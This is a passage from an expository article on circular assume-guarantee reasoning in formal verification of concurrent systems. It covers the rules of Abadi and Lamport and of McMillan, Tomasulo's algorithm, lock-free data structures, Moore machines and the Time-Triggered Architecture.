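Finally, if the assumption fails, the safety part of the guarantee must hold for at least one more step. It does in this program, because no step changes both *a* and *b*. A step that violates the assumption by changing *b* leaves *a* as it was, so it can't break a guarantee about *a*. Abadi and Lamport call two properties orthogonal if no single step makes both false. They prove that a guarantee holds one step longer than an assumption exactly when it holds as long as the assumption and the two are orthogonal. In programs where only one component acts at a time, an engineer can therefore prove the simpler "as long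 as" condition and get the extra step from the form of the program.

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) explains that this requirement turns the proof that a component meets its guarantee into an induction on the number of steps. Without the requirement, the proof could use an assumption that already includes that guarantee, which would be circular.

With this method, nobody has to examine both detailed processes at once. This saves little in a program with two variables, and Abadi and Lamport concede that the procedure may seem complicated for such a trivial example. They expected it to help with systems too large to verify by hand, where a computer could check each component but not the whole. Their main example is a circuit for multiplying numbers, which Kurshan and Lamport verified in 1993. Such a multiplier can be built from four multipliers for numbers half as long,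 each of those from four smaller ones, and so on. The proof follows the same pattern, using a more general form of the theorem to get from each size to the next.

### Two queues in a row

The proof for the divisor program used the fact that no step changes both *a* and *b*. When engineers combine components that already have their own specifications, there may be nothing to ensure this. Abadi and Lamport use two queues that communicate by the handshake to show what can go wrong.

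A queue receives values on one channel, stores up to *N* of them, and sends them in the same order on another. If the output of one queue feeds the input of a second, the pair should behave like a single queue with room for 2*N* + 1 values. The extra place is the channel between them, which can hold a value that the first queue has sent but the second has not yet acknowledged.

Each queue assumes that its environment follows the handshake protocol, and guarantees to follow it too and to pass the values on correctly. In Abadi and Lamport's specification, only one thing happens at a time, so a queue never acknowledges an input and sends an output in the same step, and its environment never delivers a new value and acknowledges an old one in the same step. Surprisingly, the specifications of the two small queues do not imply the specification of the large one.

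One problem is that the first queue can acknowledge an input in the same step that the second sends an output. Neither queue's specification forbids this, since neither mentions the channel at the far end of the other. But the large queue must not do both in the same step, so the pair can break the large queue's guarantee.

A worse case leaves a component free to do anything. Suppose the first queue puts a value on the middle channel in the same step that the outside receiver acknowledges a value from the second queue. The first queue has obeyed its specification, which doesn't mention the receiver, and the receiver has obeyed the large queue's assumption, which doesn't mention the middle channel. But both of the second queue's inputs have changed at once, which violates its assumption. The second queue may therefore send garbage in the next step, even though the large queue's assumption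 still holds and its guarantee is still in force.

In the proof about the first breach, a component's assumption could fail only if another component had broken a guarantee. Here the second queue's assumption fails even though every party has met its own specification. The assumption covers the relative timing of two parties' actions, which no single party's guarantee covers.

Abadi and Lamport's remedy is a disjointness condition, which requires that no step change the outputs of two different components. For the queues, it applies to three groups of variables: the outputs of the first queue, those of the second, and those of the environment, which consists of the outside sender and receiver. The theorem needs no change, because one can treat the condition as the guarantee of an extra component that has no assumption. Hypothesis 1 then becomes provable for both queues, and the pair implements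 the large queue in every behaviour that satisfies the condition.

The condition can't be written into each component's own assumption, as Lamport explains in the 2025 book. The assumption would have to rule out any step in which a variable outside the component changes together with one of the component's outputs. The component might run alongside any of infinitely many variables, and a formula can mention only finitely many.

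The disjointness condition is a modelling choice and doesn't require real circuits to act one at a time. If the actions of two components are independent, one can describe them as happening in either order. Alternatively, one can write the queue's specification to allow simultaneous changes. Abadi and Lamport note that the original claim about the two queues is then provable without the disjointness condition, although they usually find such specifications harder to write and reason about.

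### The restriction to safety assumptions

The method's main limitation comes from hypothesis 1, which derives each component's assumption from closures. Closures are safety properties, so in practice the assumption must be one too. For example, a sender may assume that the receiver never acknowledges at the wrong time, but not that it eventually acknowledges.

In the 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport give a partial way around this, which is to move the liveness part of an assumption into the guarantee. The sender then assumes only that the receiver never breaks the protocol. It guarantees that it will follow the protocol and, *if* the receiver acknowledges every value, that it will eventually send every value. The new specification allows the same implementations as the old one, provided that an environment that has obeyed the safety part of the assumption so far can always go on to satisfy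 the liveness part, whatever the component does. Otherwise, a component might meet its specification by forcing its environment to violate the liveness part.

Moving the liveness into the guarantees doesn't make the "eventually 1" example work, however. The guarantees would become "if *d* is eventually 1, so is *c*" and "if *c* is eventually 1, so is *d*", with no assumptions. Hypothesis 1 would then be true, but hypothesis 2b would fail, because both guarantees are true when neither variable ever reaches 1. Lamport's 2025 version of the Decomposition Theorem lets one component use another's liveness guarantee if the components come in a fixed order and each uses only the guarantees of those before it.

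The theorems have also had little practical use. By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied the Composition Theorem only to toy examples, and they thought decomposition would be enough for most practical purposes. Thirty years later, Lamport knows of no case in which industry has used decomposition to verify a program. Composition would be useful for systems built from ready-made components that have precise specifications and interact with their environment in complex ways, but Lamport writes that such components "do not seem to exist now".

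## Can components rely on each other to finish something eventually?

Suppose a program multiplies two numbers, adds 1 to the product and then multiplies the sum by 2. In a processor with a separate adder and multiplier, the adder waits for the multiplier, and then the multiplier waits for the adder. To prove that the multiplier eventually produces each of its results, an engineer must assume the same about the adder, and vice versa. Abadi and Lamport's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it derives every assumption from safety properties alone. McMillan cites processors with several execution units as the reason for a circular rule that also covers liveness.

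### The constrains operator

McMillan's rule works with claims about single steps of a behaviour, where the steps are numbered from 0. For example, the claim "*c* is 0" might be true at step 3 and false at step 4. A guarantee has the form "always *p*", meaning that the claim *p* is true at every step.

For two claims *p* and *q*, the formula q ▷ p, read "*q* constrains *p*", is true of a behaviour if *p* holds at each step whenever *q* held at all earlier steps. For example, if *q* first fails at step 5, *p* must hold from step 0 to step 5 but can be true or false from step 6 onwards. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so *p* must hold there whether or not *q* holds.

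The operator is shorthand for a formula of linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing behaviours that many model checkers accept. In this logic, "q U r" (*q* until *r*) is true if *r* holds at some step and *q* holds at every step before it. So "q U ¬p" describes the failure that the promise has to exclude, a step at which *p* is false even though *q* held at all earlier steps. Negating it gives the definition:

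> q ▷ p = ¬(q U ¬p)

If *p* and *q* concern only the current state, q ▷ p is equivalent to Abadi and Lamport's one-step-longer specification with the assumption "always *q*" and the guarantee "always *p*". The two forms differ when the claims concern the future.

### The rule for two components

Rushby writes McMillan's rule for two components like this:

> ⟨H⟩ M₁ ⟨q ▷ p⟩
> ⟨H⟩ M₂ ⟨p ▷ q⟩
> therefore ⟨H⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨always (p and q)⟩

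H is any further assumption that both proofs need, and it can be "true". Unlike *p* and *q*, it remains an assumption in the conclusion, so somebody must establish it separately.

The proof is by induction on the step number, as for Abadi and Lamport's specifications. Take any behaviour of the composition that satisfies H, and suppose that *p* and *q* both hold at every step before step *i*. Both components allow the behaviour, so it satisfies both q ▷ p and p ▷ q. At step *i*, *p* therefore follows from the first formula and *q* from the second. This argument also covers step 0, which has no earlier steps, so *p* and *q* hold at every step.

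Rushby explains that the premises use the operator ▷ because it puts times *t* and *t* + 1 together in the guarantee, and an induction has to reason from one time to the next within a single formula. A more obvious way to write the first premise, as a triple that assumes *q* up to time *t* and guarantees *p* up to time *t* + 1, would put the two times on opposite sides of the component. If a component has finitely many states, a model checker can automatically test the premise written with ▷.

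McMillan only sketched an argument that the rule was sound. Rushby and several colleagues checked it with PVS, a program that verifies each inference in a proof. They defined linear temporal logic in a few dozen lines, represented each component by the steps it allows, and defined a composition as allowing only the steps that both components allow. Two lemmas translate "always" and ▷ into statements about numbered steps, and the rest of the proof is the induction above. Rushby reports that the first attempt was long and difficult, and that other groups had apparently spent months on similar projects without success. The final proof takes about ten lines. It covers only two components, but Rushby expected that extending it to any number would be a technical exercise that added no insight.

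### Giving "eventually" a date

The induction does not depend on the content of *p* and *q*. In Rushby's theorem they can be any formulas of linear temporal logic, including ones about the future. For instance, *p* could be "if a request arrives now, a reply eventually follows".

This claim is true or false at each step of a complete behaviour, even though an observer at that step could not know which. If a request arrives at step 7 and never gets a reply, the claim is false at step 7, although this depends on what happens later. The induction needs only a truth value at each step, because it relies on there being a first step at which some claim is false.

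Abadi and Lamport's extra step adds nothing to a promise to finish something eventually, because their definition requires only that *some* continuation would keep the promise. McMillan's operator evaluates the claim on the continuation that actually occurs. This makes the premises harder to prove, because the proof for each component must show that its replies arrive, using only what the component may assume about earlier steps.

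### Which claims may use each other at the same step?

The two-component rule never lets the proof of one claim assume another claim at the same step. This is often too strict. In a processor, for example, an instruction's result depends on its inputs, and the claims about both concern the step at which the instruction entered. McMillan's general rule allows same-step assumptions as long as they don't form a circle.

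The engineer begins with a set of claims, all of which should hold at every step, and chooses two sets of assumptions for each claim *p*:

- Δ(p) contains the claims that the proof of *p* at step *t* may assume at all steps before *t*. Any claim can be in this set, including *p* itself.
- Θ(p) contains the claims that the proof may also assume at step *t*. Each of these must come before *p* in a fixed order.

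The order must be well-founded, meaning that no chain of earlier and earlier claims goes on forever. With finitely many claims, it is enough to list them so that each uses, at the same step, only those above it. McMillan's printed theorem swaps the two sets when it states this condition, which contradicts the explanation just before it. Namjoshi and Trefler state the condition correctly in their version of the rule, which they call C1.

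For each claim, the engineer then proves:

> Δ(p) ▷ (if Θ(p), then p)

*p* holds at step *t* if everything in Δ(p) held at all earlier steps and everything in Θ(p) holds at *t*. Namjoshi and Trefler require each proof to leave out at least one component of the system, since otherwise checking the entire system for every claim would count as applying the rule.

The soundness proof adds one choice to the argument about the first breach. Suppose some claim fails, and let *k* be the first step at which any claim fails. Several claims may fail at step *k*, so choose one, *p*, with no failing claim before it in the order. Everything in Θ(p) comes before *p*, so it holds at step *k*. Everything in Δ(p) held at all earlier steps, because *k* is the first step with a failure. What the engineer proved about *p* then implies that *p* holds at step *k*, a contradiction.

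In SMV, McMillan's verification program, the user describes these choices with a proof graph. Each claim is a node, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the proof of the second assumes the first. An arrow is called a unit-delay edge if the assumption covers only the steps before the current one. In a finite graph, the condition on the order is that every cycle contains at least one unit-delay edge. The equations x = y and y = x fail this condition because neither arrow is a unit-delay edge.

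Claims that aren't on any cycle can have any form, and a proof can assume them for all time, as in an ordinary one-way chain. A single graph can therefore combine both kinds of reasoning, with the circular rule applying only to claims on a cycle. SMV uses the graph to generate the formulas that a model checker has to verify.

### Instructions that wait for each other's results

McMillan's main example is Tomasulo's algorithm, which executes instructions out of order so that a slow instruction doesn't hold up every instruction behind it. Each instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station for its operands, or input values. If an operand isn't ready, the station stores a tag identifying the station whose instruction will produce it.

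Once an instruction has its operands, it goes to an execution unit. The result, labelled with the tag of the station it came from, then travels along a shared bus. Stations waiting for that tag copy the value, and the station that held the finished instruction becomes free.

The goal is to prove that every instruction in a reservation station eventually finishes. McMillan divides it into two claims for each station:

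| Claim at step *t* | What its proof may assume |
|---|---|
| Operands: if the station holds an instruction, the operands eventually arrive | Results, at steps before *t* |
| Results: if the station holds an instruction, the station eventually becomes free | Operands, at steps up to and including *t* |

Each claim depends on the other, so neither can be proved first. But an instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one step before any instruction that waits for that value. So for an instruction that enters at step *t*, the proof about operands needs the claim about results only at earlier steps. This arrow is therefore a unit-delay edge, which breaks the cycle. The arrow in the other direction needs no delay.

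In the program at the start of this section, suppose the multiplication enters at step 2, the addition at step 3 and the doubling at step 4. The doubling gets its operand, and so finishes, if the addition finishes. The addition likewise finishes if the multiplication does. The multiplication's operands are already available, so the chain of dependencies ends there. A longer program gives a longer chain, but each link still leads to an earlier instruction.

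The proof also has to cover processors of any size. To check an operand, McMillan considers one consuming station, one producing station and one register at a time, and SMV discards the rest. With *n* of each there would be *n*³ cases, but they are so alike that SMV needs to check only two: one where the consumer and producer are different stations, and one where they are the same. To check results, McMillan considers one execution unit at a time. When an instruction enters, the processor hasn't yet assigned it to a unit, so the proof divides the cases according to which unit the instruction *will* be in when it is next in execution.

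*The circular compositional proof* (2003), a page of the SMV tutorial, shows how SMV can check the two halves of the design separately. When SMV checks the operands, it lets the result bus carry any values consistent with what the proof assumes about results. When it checks the results, it treats the operands the same way. Neither check has to include the logic that produces the other values.

There were five checks, each with at most 20 state variables, or at most about a million combinations if each variable is a single bit. Generating and checking everything took 3.2 seconds of processor time on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units.

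The conclusion depends on a fairness assumption. The design contains arbiters, circuits that choose which of several waiting instructions goes next. The conclusion would be false if an arbiter passed over the same instruction forever, so McMillan has to assume that none does. The circular argument shows only that instructions don't block each other indefinitely.

### Why the waiting processes fail the test

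In Rushby's example of deadlock, one process sets *x* to 1 after it sees that *y* is 1, and the other sets *y* to 1 after it sees that *x* is 1. Let *p* be "*x* is eventually 1" and *q* be "*y* is eventually 1".

McMillan's rule doesn't apply, because its first premise is false at step 0. There are no earlier steps at which to assume *q*, so the first process would have to bring *x* to 1 in every environment, but it never does if *y* stays at 0 forever. The second premise is false for the same reason.

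All the later steps would pass. At step 1, the first process could assume that *q* was true at step 0, meaning that *y* eventually becomes 1, and conclude that *x* does too. The one-step delay doesn't prevent this, because "*y* is eventually 1" means the same at step 0 as at step 1 while both processes are still waiting. In Tomasulo's algorithm, by contrast, going back a step leads to a different instruction, which entered earlier and so has fewer others to wait for.

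Perhaps the trouble is that "eventually" sets no deadline. Henzinger observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) that a promise to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property, while a promise to respond eventually is a classic liveness property. If *x* must be 1 by step 10, we can check at step 10 whether it is. So we can suppose that both processes have deadlines.

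Suppose each process reacts one step after it sees a 1, and never changes its variable back. Let *p* now be "if it is step 10 or later, *x* is 1", and let *q* say the same about *y*. Both claims are true at step 0 because they only restrict the variables from step 10 on. But the premise for the first process fails at step 10. The claim *q* holds at steps 0 to 9 whatever the value of *y*, so *y* could still be 0 at step 9, and then *x* is 0 at step 10.

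Giving the two processes different deadlines doesn't help. Let *x* be due at step *a* and *y* at step *b*. The first process can meet its deadline only if *y* is due earlier, so *a* must be at least *b* + 1. For the same reason, *b* must be at least *a* + 1 for the second process, and no two numbers satisfy both conditions.

Suppose instead that the second process sets *y* to 1 at step 3 without waiting for anything, and that *y* is due at step 3 and *x* at step 4. The second process meets its deadline whatever *x* does, so p ▷ q is true. The first process may assume at step 4 that *y* was 1 at step 3, so it has set *x* to 1 by then, and q ▷ p is also true. The rule then proves that both processes meet their deadlines, but only because the second acts without waiting for the first.

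If the processes could react within the same step, *a* and *b* could be equal, and the arithmetic would no longer rule out the original pair. But each proof would then have to assume the other's claim at the same step, so each claim would have to come before the other in the order of proof, which is impossible.

Deadlines make failures visible, but to set them the engineer must know how long everything takes. McMillan's proof of Tomasulo's algorithm instead assumes that an arbiter never passes over an instruction forever. This assumption puts no fixed limit on the wait, so the proof shows that every instruction eventually finishes but gives no time limit.

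### Circular reasoning for safety, with liveness on top

Another way to prove that components which interact in both directions eventually finish is to use circular reasoning only for safety, and then prove liveness in layers, each relying only on the layers already complete. Gotsman, Cook and colleagues developed this method in *Proving That Non-Blocking Algorithms Don't Block* (2009) for data structures that threads share without locks.

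Their simplest example is a stack, a list in which threads add and remove items at the top. To add an item, a thread reads which item is on top, prepares a new item that points to it, and then tries to make the new item the top one. The last step uses an instruction that succeeds only if the top item hasn't changed since the thread read it. If another thread has changed it, the attempt fails and the thread starts again.

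An unlucky thread could keep failing forever while others add and remove items. The stack is nevertheless lock-free, which means that some thread always completes its operation. Gotsman and colleagues show that, to prove this, it is enough to show that any fixed number of operations running at once all finish. Their argument has two layers:

1. No thread changes the top of the stack infinitely often. A thread makes one successful change and then its operation is over.
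2. If no other thread changes the top infinitely often, a thread's own attempt eventually succeeds, because at some point the others stop interfering.

In the first layer, each thread assumes only that the others limit their changes to certain kinds. These are safety assumptions, so the threads can rely on each other circularly. As in Abadi and Lamport's rule, a thread may assume only the closure of another's guarantee, which is the part that a finite history can violate. The second layer uses a liveness assumption that the first layer has already established for every thread.

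A more elaborate stack needs a third layer. When a thread adding an item collides with one removing an item, the first can hand the item directly to the second without touching the stack. Threads find each other by writing their names in a shared array, and a write can also take repeated attempts. The new middle layer is that no thread writes in the array infinitely often, provided no other thread changes the top of the stack infinitely often.

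Gotsman and colleagues warn that one can't remove the first layer and prove the middle layer by letting each thread assume the other's version of the middle layer. Each thread's guarantee would then be that it stops if the other stops, and both guarantees would hold even if both threads ran forever.

The method is easy to automate because the guarantees are simple. Each one lists the kinds of change a thread can make and marks those it makes only finitely often. A tool starts with no marks and tries to prove that every operation finishes. If it can't, it looks for a kind of change that it can now prove happens only finitely often, marks it and tries again. The tool proved seven published algorithms lock-free, six of them in under ten minutes each. The seventh, a linked list, took about eight hours, which Gotsman and colleagues attribute to unoptimised parts of their software.

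In these algorithms, no thread ever has to wait for a particular other thread to act. With locks, a thread may have to wait until another releases the lock, and safety alone can't show that this will happen. *TaDA Live* points out that a thread may always be allowed to release a lock without ever doing so. To prove that the release eventually happens, the logic arranges obligations in layers and lets a thread wait only for obligations in a lower layer than its own.

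One of the paper's examples resembles the waiting processes. The first thread waits for *x* to become 1 and then sets *y* to 1, and the second waits for *y* and then sets *x*. The first thread still has to set *y* while it waits, so the obligation to set *x* must be in a lower layer than the obligation to set *y*. The second thread requires the opposite, so no assignment of layers satisfies both. If the second thread instead sets *x* before it starts waiting, it has no obligation while it waits. The proof then succeeds because one side acts first, as in the example with deadlines.

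Fixed layers are awkward when components take turns waiting for each other forever. *Lilo* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one thread repeatedly writes 1 to a shared variable and the other repeatedly writes 2, each waiting after its write for the variable to change. Each thread depends on the other in every round. *TaDA Live* proves only that programs terminate, and Lee and colleagues consider it unclear how its method could handle dependencies that continue indefinitely. But each wait ends because of a write that follows from an earlier write, so each step depends only on earlier ones, as instructions do in Tomasulo's algorithm.

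Lee and colleagues' own logic handles this example. Each new obligation comes with a finite supply of credits, and the thread that holds it must use some up whenever it gives other threads a chance to run. Waiting in a loop for another obligation also uses up credits. An obligation must therefore start with more credits than any obligation it waits for, so two obligations can't wait for each other. Lee and colleagues checked the logic and its examples with Coq, a proof assistant similar in purpose to PVS.

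### Liveness proofs without separate components

Proving liveness by splitting up a system still takes human work. The Tomasulo proof was fast, but someone had to choose the claims, the arrows and the cases. McMillan's *Toward Liveness Proofs at Scale* (2024) describes engineers at Apple who could prove safety for models of a computer's memory system but found liveness excessively difficult. Instead of the circular rule, they had been using a tool that turned each liveness problem into a safety problem about a more complicated program, which they then had to understand.

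McMillan's new method avoids dividing the system into components, because engineers find it hard to write complete specifications of what each component assumes and guarantees. Instead, they identify a finite set that keeps shrinking until the desired event happens. For example, a queue might deliver its messages in order of their time stamps, with each new message getting a later stamp than the last. To show that a particular message eventually arrives, engineers can use the set of waiting messages whose stamps are no later than its own. New messages can't join this set, and each delivery removes one, so the message must eventually arrive.

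McMillan tested the method on a model that Apple supplied, with any number of processor cores, in which requests can overtake or block each other. The first complete proof used 26 intermediate results and took about 90 hours of work. The method could not yet prove two of these results, so McMillan proved them by model checking a small abstract model and transferring the results to the full one. This was complex and slow, and McMillan later extended the method to prove those two results as well.

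## What do the sound rules have in common?

Abadi and Lamport's rule and McMillan's look different, but both soundness proofs work by showing that there can't be an earliest point at which a guarantee fails. To see what makes this possible, we can split each guarantee into one fact per step, such as "*c* is 0 at step 5", and draw an arrow from each fact to every other fact that its proof uses.

The arrows can go back and forth between components. In the copying processes, "*c* is 0 at step 5" uses "*d* is 0 at step 4", which uses "*c* is 0 at step 3". But all the facts are guaranteed to be true only if every path along the arrows eventually stops. If one fact were false, then because its proof is correct, it would have to use another false fact, which would have to use another, and so on. The false facts would form a path that never stops, which contradicts the condition.

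In Abadi and Lamport's rule, a claim at one step relies only on claims at earlier steps. McMillan's rule also lets a claim rely on others at the same step, but only on those higher up in a fixed list. A chain of reliance can move up the list within a step, but from the top it can continue only to an earlier step. So any cycle of reliance between claims includes at least one move back in time, and no chain can go back past the first step.

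### Why a delay needs a first step

If time had no beginning, a delay between the copying processes would not be enough. Both variables could have been 1 forever, with each process copying the other's earlier 1.

Continuous time causes trouble even if it has a beginning. Suppose each of two components promises that its variable is 0 at any moment if the other variable was 0 at all earlier moments. Let both variables be 0 at time 0 and 1 at every later moment. Both components keep their promises, because at any moment after time 0 the other variable was already 1 at some earlier moment. But there is no first moment at which either variable is 1, so the argument about the first breach does not apply.

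Maier (2003) makes the requirement precise in *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. It must be possible to build every property from pieces whose order has no infinite descending sequence. The integers and the real numbers fail this test. Maier could not prove that every sound circular rule needs such an order, but found evidence that rules like the ones below often do.

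### Machines with a built-in delay

The rules of Abadi and Lamport and of McMillan include the order in the formulas that an engineer has to prove. Other rules build it into the machines, so the formulas don't need to include it.

A Moore machine has input ports, output ports and an internal state. Its outputs at each step depend only on its current state, and its current inputs affect only the next state. Every state has at least one next state for each combination of inputs, so the machine can always take a step, whatever its inputs. Two Moore machines are compatible if they have no output port in common.

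The circular rule for Moore machines involves two component machines, M₁ and M₂, and two simpler machines, S₁ and S₂, that serve as their specifications. One machine refines a second if the second allows every finite history that the first allows.

> S₂ ∥ M₁ refines S₁
> S₁ ∥ M₂ refines S₂
> therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ refines S₁ ∥ S₂

If each specification's outputs are among those of its component, the only other condition is that M₁ and M₂ are compatible. An engineer can check this by comparing two lists of ports.

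These premises are the same conditional promises as in the unrestricted rule, with no extra step. They are safe here because the definition of a Moore machine excludes the counterexamples. A component that keeps *x* equal to *y* at every instant is not a Moore machine, because its output depends on its current input. The ban on shared outputs would not have excluded this loop, because one component controls *x* and the other controls *y*.

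The ban on shared outputs is needed when both guarantees are "the display never overflows". A Moore machine can't restrict its inputs, so a specification that restricts the display must have the display as an output. Two such specifications share an output and are therefore incompatible. A specification of this kind can't express "eventually 1" at all, because refinement compares only finite histories.

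### Reliance within a single round

Moore machines exclude a lot of ordinary hardware, such as an AND gate, whose output depends on its inputs in the same clock cycle. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) describes a model that allows such reactions but makes them happen in order.

In this model, time is a sequence of rounds, and each variable has an old and a new value in every round. A component can read old values freely, but it must wait for another variable to be updated before using its new value. Alur and Henzinger say that *x* awaits *y* if the new value of *x* can depend on the new value of *y*. Two components are compatible if they control different variables and their combined "awaits" relations contain no cycle. The circular rule then has the same form as the one for Moore machines.

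A component can therefore copy *y* into *x* in two ways. If *x* takes the new value of *y*, the two are equal at the end of every round, and *x* awaits *y*. If *x* takes the old value, the copy is one round late and *x* awaits nothing. In the same-instant loop, *x* and *y* await each other, so the two components are incompatible. Delaying the copy in either component removes the cycle.

The condition applies to variables, so two components can depend on each other within one round. In one of Alur and Henzinger's examples, a receiver signals that it is ready, the sender detects the signal and transmits a message, and the receiver copies the message, all in the same round. There is no cycle because the "ready" signal doesn't await the transmission.

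Like SMV's ban on loops, the condition rejects some harmless circuits. A transparent latch passes its input through while a control signal is on, and otherwise holds its output steady. Suppose two latches feed each other, and one is on exactly when the other is off. Only one passes data at any moment, so the circuit works. But each output *can* depend on the other, and under the definition any possible dependency counts, so the condition rejects the circuit. Alur and Henzinger solve this by delaying each latch by one round and then treating several rounds as a single clock cycle.

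Alur and Henzinger prove the rule by induction on histories that may end partway through a round, with some variables updated and others not. They call it crucial that every history of a component can be extended. To see why, suppose specifications could stop. Let S₁ and S₂ each allow every history of up to three steps and none longer. Then S₂ ∥ M₁ also stops after three steps, so it never violates S₁, and the first premise is true. The second is true for the same reason. But M₁ ∥ M₂ keeps running, and its fourth step violates both specifications.

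### When two guarantees fail together

Maier calls this situation blocking. Two guarantees block each other in a system if the system allows a history that violates both, although every shorter beginning of that history satisfies both. Both guarantees are then first violated at the same moment.

If the guarantees p₁ and p₂ don't block each other in a system s, the unrestricted circular rule is sound for them. Its premises are that every history of s that satisfies one guarantee also satisfies the other. Suppose all shorter beginnings of a history of s satisfy both guarantees. Since p₁ and p₂ don't block each other, the history satisfies at least one of them. By the premises, it then satisfies the other too. By induction, every history of s satisfies both.

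When *x* and *y* jump from 0 to 1 together, "*x* is always 0" and "*y* is always 0" block each other, because the same step violates both. Less obviously, "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1" also block each other. To cover liveness, Maier counts complete infinite behaviours as histories too, each coming after all its finite beginnings. If *c* and *d* stay at 0 forever, every finite beginning counts as satisfying both properties, since both could still come true, but the complete behaviour satisfies neither. The endless wait is therefore the same failure as the simultaneous jump, except that it happens after all the steps rather than at a particular one.

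Applying this idea to Moore machines takes some care. Suppose one machine always outputs 1 on its port, and another always outputs 2 on a different port. A first step with 0 on both ports violates both specifications, so the specifications block each other even though the machines don't interact. Maier avoids this by recording each step one port at a time. Each addition then gives a value to a single port. At least one of the machines doesn't control that port, and the value can't violate that machine's specification, so the addition violates at most one specification. Starting a new step violates neither, because a Moore machine can always take another step.

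Abadi and Lamport had handled simultaneous changes by requiring that no step change the outputs of two components. Here components can still change their outputs together, and only the record of those changes is ordered. For components that react within a round, the record must list each port after the ports it depends on, which is possible exactly when the dependencies have no cycle.

Maier (2001), in *A Set-Theoretic Framework for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, proposed doing the induction for the circular step once, in an abstract setting, so that a new kind of system would require only a check of the side condition. The 2003 thesis uses this approach to obtain the rule for Moore machines, a version that compares branching trees of possible histories, and rules for one-step-longer specifications. Some systems don't fit, such as those written in the process language CCS, because Maier's algebra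 assumes that running two copies of a process is the same as running one, which isn't true in CCS.

The side condition can also be hard to check. If both guarantees are the same, they are non-blocking only in systems that already satisfy them, so checking the condition means checking whether the system satisfies the guarantees. Maier uses such a case to show that no algorithm can decide non-blocking in general. The rules for Moore machines and reactive modules are useful because a simple check of ports or dependencies establishes non-blocking.

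### "Always" and "eventually" as fixed points

There is another way to see why circular reasoning suits "always" better than "eventually". Each can be defined by an equation that mentions itself:

> always *p* = *p* now, and always *p* from the next step
> eventually *p* = *p* now, or eventually *p* from the next step

A solution of such an equation is called a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same property back. An equation can have more than one fixed point. The property "false" also solves the first equation, because "*p* now, and false" is false, and "true" also solves the second. "Always *p*" is the greatest fixed point of its equation, meaning the solution that the most behaviours satisfy. "Eventually *p*" is the least fixed point of its equation, the solution that the fewest satisfy.

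We can reach the greatest fixed point by starting with "true", which every behaviour satisfies, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. This gives "*p* holds for the first step", then "*p* holds for the first two steps", and so on. Each stage removes the behaviours in which *p* fails at the next step. For the least fixed point, we start with "false". The stages are then "*p* holds at the first step", "*p* holds at at least one of the first two steps", and so on, and each one adds behaviours.

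A circular proof uses induction to take both guarantees from one stage to the next. For an "always" guarantee, the induction can begin because every behaviour satisfies the first stage. But no behaviour satisfies the first stage of an "eventually" guarantee, so if each component reaches the next stage only after the other has reached the current one, neither ever advances.

A single equation can produce both kinds of property. One example is "a value arrives now, or the display is blank now and this same property holds from the next step". Its least fixed point is "the display stays blank until a value arrives, and a value does arrive". Its greatest fixed point also includes the behaviour in which the display stays blank forever, so the greatest fixed point is the closure of the least.

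McMillan's rule can handle "eventually" because it puts it inside an "always", and the induction goes through the stages of the outer "always".

### Clocks and membership in the Time-Triggered Architecture

The Time-Triggered Architecture is a network for safety-critical controls in cars and aircraft, such as electronic brakes. Its computers, or nodes, take turns broadcasting on a fixed timetable, so their clocks must agree closely. *An Overview of Formal Verification For the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Rushby, 2002) describes how two of the architecture's algorithms depend on each other.

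The nodes resynchronise their clocks several hundred times a second. A node works out how far its clock differs from another's by comparing a message's arrival time with its scheduled time. It takes four such readings, ignores the largest and the smallest, and adjusts its clock by the average of the other two. A single faulty clock can't pull this average outside the range of the good readings, but several could. So nodes take readings only from current members of the group, which excludes any node the others have found to be faulty.

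To track the members, each node keeps its own list of the nodes that appear to be working. The timetable sets when each message is due, so a node can detect a missing message, but only if its clock is right.

Each algorithm uses the other's result from the previous round, so McMillan's rule seems to fit, with rounds as its steps. In 2002, though, Rushby still listed proving that the two algorithms work together as a future challenge. He also noted that this would be an unusual use of the rule, because the two "components" are layers of one protocol that run on the same nodes.

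Starting the chain of rounds is a hard problem in this system. When the network starts up, there are no synchronised clocks or membership lists. A node that receives nothing for some time broadcasts a wake-up message, and the others synchronise to it. But several nodes may do this at about the same time, and their messages may collide. With a simple start-up algorithm, the network can split into groups that are each synchronised internally but have not detected one another.

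The proof also needs assumptions about faults. These assumptions would take the place of H in McMillan's rule and remain in the conclusion. The membership algorithm, for example, assumes that faults arrive at least two rounds apart, and that either one node or all of them miss a faulty broadcast. Engineers must show separately, by statistical or experimental methods, that these assumptions are likely enough to hold.

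If they fail, the induction stops. A burst of radiation could leave the nodes with lists that disagree, and a proof that agreement continues from one round to the next doesn't help then. The designers therefore added a way to restore agreement. Each node counts the messages that match its own list and those that don't, and shuts down before its next broadcast unless the matches outnumber the rest. This may remove some healthy nodes, but it is meant to leave the remaining nodes in agreement so that the algorithm can continue.

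### A checklist for circular proofs

All these rules also require the proof for each component to cover every environment that satisfies the component's assumption, not just its actual partner. In the rule for Moore machines, M₁ runs alongside the specification S₂ rather than M₂, so the proof covers everything S₂ allows. An engineer can then replace M₂ with another machine that meets S₂ under the same assumption without checking M₁ again.

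Each condition in the table excludes a different way for a circular proof to fail:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The guarantees hold in the first state. | Both copying processes start at 1 and copy each other's 1 forever, although neither would ever have changed a 0 to a 1 by itself. |
| Every breach happens at a definite step. | Two processes wait for each other forever, and there is no step at which either has broken its promise to finish. |
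| Every cycle of reliance includes a delay, so that dependencies within a step form no cycle. | Two components that keep *x* and *y* equal with no delay let both jump from 0 to 1 together. |
| Each output belongs to only one component. | Two components guarantee that the same display never overflows, and each relies on the other to prevent it. |
| The premises cover every permitted environment. | Engineers check a display only with one-digit numbers, because the sender has never sent anything else. The sender then sends 37, as its guarantee allows, and the display overflows. |

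## Can these rules prove everything true, and who finds the assumptions?

A sound rule is useless if it never applies to any system. Ideally, a rule is also complete, meaning that it can prove every true conclusion of its kind. Namjoshi and Trefler found that McMillan's rule and Abadi and Lamport's rule are both incomplete, using counterexamples only a few lines long.

### Four tokens in a circle

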